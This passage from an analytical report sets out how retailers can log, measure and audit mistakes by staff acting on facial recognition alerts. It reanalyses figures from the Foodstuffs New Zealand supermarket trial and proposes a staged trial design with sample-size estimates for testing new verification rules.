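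The retailer should handle the complaint even when the supplier caused the mistake. A customer can't tell whether the software, the watchlist or the manager was wrong, and shouldn't have to find out before anyone will help. If the supplier was at fault, the retailer can recover the compensation from it afterwards.

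## Measuring whether the procedure works

Investigating a complaint can establish what went wrong for one shopper. To find out how often staff make mistakes and whether a new rule helps, an organisation needs records of every flag, including those staff dismissed and those nobody complained about.

### What to record for each flag

A log should record each step separately, because an entry such as "wrong person" doesn't show whether the software, the reviewers or the employee who approached the customer made the mistake.

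| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Flag | Time, watchlist entry, similarity score and the threshold in force that day |
| Verification | Who reviewed the flag, what each person answered, and whether they had already heard a colleague's answer |
| Action | Whether staff did nothing, watched the person, spoke to them, asked them to leave or called the police, and when |
| Outcome | Right person, false match, correct match but wrong customer, or never established |
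| Correction | When and how staff learned of a mistake, and when the last recipient saw the stand-down |

The outcome field needs a "never established" option because a blank could mean that staff didn't know the outcome or that they didn't fill in the form. Rite Aid's staff left the field blank for about two-thirds of alerts.

Staff can approach the wrong customer because the system made a false match, or because the match was correct but they mistook someone else for the person flagged. Distinguishing these errors can change what managers do next. In the Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand, alerts went to handheld devices that showed only a close-up of the face, without hair or clothing. The privacy commissioner found that this made it harder to locate the right person, according to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*. Managers couldn't fix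 that by raising the match threshold, but they might by using a larger picture. The commissioner recommended larger pictures, and an immediate notice to staff whenever someone skips a step or identifies the wrong person.

According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the company's system stores the names of the employees who verified a match. It also emails the details of each alert to head office, which keeps them for three years, but it deletes the shopper's image at midnight. This protects shoppers' privacy, but after that an auditor can repeat the check only if the store's ordinary cameras caught the face clearly. The company could keep a locked copy of the image for a month whenever staff approach a shopper, and for a small random sample of other alerts.

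Recording a person's ethnicity is harder. Foodstuffs collected no ethnicity data during the trial, for privacy reasons, so Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* could not establish whether the trial's mistakes mainly affected Māori and Pacific shoppers. Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori data expert, told Consumer NZ that staff could have noted their own impression of a person's ethnicity. Such guesses would be unreliable, though. Where the law allows, a company could invite people to state their ethnicity when it apologises to them, and ask auditors to rate skin tone in the sampled images.

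### Choosing what to count

From a log like this, an organisation can calculate:

- precision, using only flags with a known outcome and reporting the number of unknown ones beside it
- wrongful approaches per flag, which shows how often the whole procedure fails
- wrongful approaches per approach, which is the chance that staff are speaking to the wrong person
- missed true cases, meaning the share of sought people who came in and got no response, either because the software missed them or because staff rejected a correct flag
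- time to stand-down, from the decision to cancel a flag until the last recipient has read the cancellation.

For the stand-down, the longest delay matters more than the average delay. At Kenwood High School, the principal noticed the cancellation at least 17 minutes after reviewers sent it. If the other 14 recipients read it immediately, the average delay would have been just over a minute.

A store could reduce its wrongful approaches to zero by ignoring every alert, so it should always report missed cases alongside them.

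An organisation should also compare these measures between groups, but wrongful approaches are usually too rare for a reliable comparison. The Foodstuffs trial had nine known cases. If Māori shoppers received 20% of all approaches (an invented figure) and staff made mistakes equally often with everyone, there would still be about a 9% chance that four or more of the nine mistakes involved Māori shoppers. That would be over twice their share of approaches.

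The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm would reveal more about the software because there are many more of them. In its *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner was not completely confident that the software had overcome bias against Māori and Pacific people, and relied on human checks to limit any that remained. Testing those checks would require comparing the false matches that staff rejected with the ones they accepted, for each group.

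### What the Foodstuffs records show

The number of known mistakes in the trial grew as people looked more closely. In September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island (2024) reported one misidentification and four other cases in which staff found out who the customer was only after speaking to them. Consumer NZ reasonably counted all five as mistakes, and the final evaluation found nine.

Consumer NZ also objected to the company's choice of denominator. One mistake in about 1,750 alerts sounds much rarer than five in about 875 approaches, or one in 175. Foodstuffs North Island later claimed to have been right "over 98% of the time", and quoted this next to its 1,742 alerts. Nine mistakes in about 870 approaches would fit that claim, but it is misleading as a statement about alerts because staff confirmed only 69% of them.

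Sagen takes a much larger figure from the inquiry's report, which sorted the stores' notes on 1,736 alerts.

| What the notes showed | Cases | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approached someone before two people had verified the match, or later found they had the wrong person | Up to 13 | 0.7% |
| Staff approached someone, but nobody recorded whether the match was right | 31 | 1.8% |
| Unclear whether the match was right and whether staff approached anyone | 73 | 4.2% |
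| Total | 117 | 6.7% |

The commissioner's office reports 1,742 alerts elsewhere, and the company first counted 1,747. The 0.7% and 6.7% figures are the same with either total.

Sagen first calls the 117 cases potential failures but later treats them as actual ones, which goes too far. All 117 would involve a misidentified person only if staff had approached someone in every unclear case and been wrong every time. In 73 cases, staff may not have approached anybody. Even some of the 13 known failures may have been correct matches that only one employee had checked.

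A rough estimate is much lower. If staff approached someone in half of the 73 cases, adding the 31 known approaches gives about 68 with an unknown result. If 1% of these were mistakes, as in the trial overall, there would be about one more misidentified person. Staff may write worse notes when something has gone wrong, so the rate could be higher. A rate of 10% would add about seven people, for a total of 16.

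However, 117 is an upper limit only if staff recorded no failures as successes. If two employees confirmed a wrong match, asked the shopper to leave and recorded a success, the case would not be among the 117. The notes also can't support the statement in Foodstuffs North Island's *OPC report finds Foodstuffs facial recognition trial met privacy standards* that two trained employees verified all alerts before any action.

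Comparing two sets of figures can expose other gaps. The NZ Herald reported that staff took no action in about a quarter of cases, which would be roughly 435 alerts. But staff left 534 alerts unconfirmed, and the rules told them not to act on those. The Herald's share is rounded and may not cover all alerts, which could explain the difference, but an auditor should still ask what staff did about the other 100 or so unconfirmed alerts.

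### Finding mistakes that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor measure of mistakes, because people may not notice a guard following them around a shop, and those whom staff eject may not know where to complain. If one in ten wrongly approached people complains, three complaints mean 30 mistakes. Arrests are an even worse measure, since none of the Metropolitan Police's six mistaken stops in 2024–25 led to one.

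Comparing written records with footage can reveal hidden mistakes. Police Professional's *PSNI can't account for thousands of use-of-force incidents* reports that inspectors did this with the police in Northern Ireland. Body-worn video showed several officers restraining someone when only one had submitted a form. In another case, officers had used handcuffs but left them off the form. Supervisors often missed such errors because their reviews were "superficial", and 13,100 notifications were outstanding. The inspectorate, HMICFRS (2026), still graded the force "adequate" at using its powers fairly.

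A retailer's auditor could pick approaches at random and, before reading the staff's notes, judge from the footage whether staff spoke to the person in the alert. The sample has to be large, because if 1% of approaches were wrong, an auditor who checked 300 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. The auditor should also watch randomly chosen hours of footage to look for ejections that staff never logged.

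Test flags, the alerts with known answers suggested earlier for training, can also measure how accurately reviewers check alerts if the supplier records each reviewer's decision. If reviewers accept 40 of 200 false test flags, their true error rate on false flags is probably between 14% and 26%. The trial stores averaged only about ten alerts a month each, so staff might recognise the test flags or tire of them. Test flags also make false alerts more common, and people tend to spot mismatched faces better when they see them more often, so the results may overstate how careful staff normally are.

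Rechecking dismissed flags shows how many correct ones staff reject. If a specialist with more time and better pictures rechecked 100 of the 534 unconfirmed alerts and found ten correct, staff would have rejected about 53 correct alerts in total. The recheck would require keeping the images past midnight.

None of these methods finds a person on the watchlist whom the software failed to flag. To find those misses, a store can start with its incident records. Foodstuffs attributes 58% of the retail crime recorded at stores with the technology between 2023 and 2025 to repeat offenders. For each repeat offender who was on the watchlist at the time of an incident, the store could check whether the system sent an alert on that visit.

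The NZ Herald quoted a company representative as saying that trial stores became about 40% better than comparison stores at recognising people they had banned. That could mean recognising 70 out of 100 instead of 50, or 14 instead of 10. In the second case, most banned people would still enter unrecognised.

### Whether the procedure caused the change

If harm falls after a store adopts a system, the cause might be the system, a quieter season or a new security guard. Foodstuffs' evaluator, Scarlatti, therefore compared the trial stores with their own past and with stores that did not have the technology, as RNZ (2024) reported. The logic is:

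effect = (trial stores after ÷ trial stores before) ÷ (comparison stores after ÷ comparison stores before) − 1

If serious incidents fell from 100 to 84 in the trial stores and stayed at 100 in the others, the effect would be −16%.

According to Sagen, the comparison stores lost interest as the trial went on and stopped reporting regularly. The evaluator ended up comparing changes in outcomes over time in stores that were not randomly assigned. Sagen concludes that the trial failed to show the technology was necessary. The missing reports make the 16% less reliable, but it could be too low or too high. In the example above, if the comparison stores still had 100 incidents but reported only 90, the apparent reduction would shrink to 7%. If they reported only in their worst months, the reduction would look bigger than it was.

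The estimate of prevented incidents began at 130, fell to about 100 in the final evaluation, and rose to 115 in Foodstuffs' 2026 assessment. Consumer NZ found the first figure implausible because the company had recorded only 130 assaults and cases of abuse across all 320 of its stores in an earlier six-month period.

If preventing 115 incidents was a 16% reduction, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 720. Scarlatti must therefore have used a much broader category than the figures Consumer NZ examined, and Scarlatti's category did include disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs recorded 7,257 "harmful events" across all its stores in 2025, which also include burglary and people breaking bans. At that rate, 25 average stores would have about 330 in seven months. The trial stores would need roughly twice the average to reach 720, which is possible if the company chose stores with a lot of crime.

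The newest estimate is that 369 serious incidents had been avoided by the beginning of July 2026, a 13% reduction since the trial began. That is about 16 a month during the trial and 12 a month since. The deterrent may be wearing off, as Sagen says often happens with cameras, or the first estimate may have been too high.

The commissioner also pointed to a fall in violence. According to interest.co.nz, 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial involved physical violence, compared with one of 48 in the second half. If the true share had stayed the same, the chance of so few violent incidents in the second half would be about 2%. But the system was running in both halves and Foodstuffs changed several rules partway through, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

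The trial also didn't compare the technology with an alternative. Before seeing the results, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner wanted to know whether the technology was better than less intrusive options at reducing serious crime. Answering that question would require a third group of stores that spent the same money on something else, such as extra guards.

### A better test of a checking rule

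A retailer that wants to change how staff check alerts can introduce the new rule store by store in random order, as police in Louisville did with de-escalation training. The hardware chain Bunnings planned to phase in facial recognition across 42 New Zealand stores from April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Bunnings introducing facial recognition to 42 New Zealand stores*. A chain of that size could run the following test once its system was in place.

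The new rule might require each reviewer to record an answer before hearing the other's. All 42 stores would follow the old rule for the first month. Then seven randomly chosen stores would switch each month, so that all of them would be following the new rule by the seventh month.

The chain should not change the threshold or the watchlist standards during the test. It should collect data automatically from the alert system and sampled footage, so that the results don't depend on busy managers sending in reports. The auditors who judge the footage should not know which rule a store was using.

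The difficulty is that wrongful approaches are rare. If p₁ is the error rate under the old rule and p₂ the rate under the new one, the number of cases needed under each rule is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The table assumes that each store has about five approaches a month, as in the Foodstuffs trial, and two false test flags.

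| What the test counts | Old rule | New rule | Cases needed under each rule | Time needed with 42 stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approaches | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 approaches | Almost 4 years |
| Wrongful approaches | 1% | 0.2% | 1,500 approaches | 14 months |
| False test flags accepted | 30% | 20% | 290 test flags | 7 months |

A real trial would need more cases than these minimums, because mistakes tend to cluster in particular stores, where the same few people check every alert. Even so, a seven-month test could plausibly show whether the new rule improves checking, while detecting a halving of the rate of wrongful approaches could take years. The chain should use test flags as its main measure and still count every wrongful approach.

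Sainsbury's staff apparently picked the wrong customer, Warren Rajah, after a correct alert. Test flags would not detect that kind of mistake. The chain could add drills in which a volunteer whom the staff don't know triggers an alert and walks around the shop. An employee would point out the person they think was flagged to a supervisor, who would then end the drill. The drills would show how often staff pick the wrong person and how often they fail to find anyone.

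A stricter check may slow the response to someone violent, so the log should record how long each decision took and whether anyone was hurt in the meantime. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) reports that the commissioner recommended independent evaluation of any future use of the technology. Before the test begins, an independent evaluator should set the delay or number of injuries at which stores must return to the old rule.
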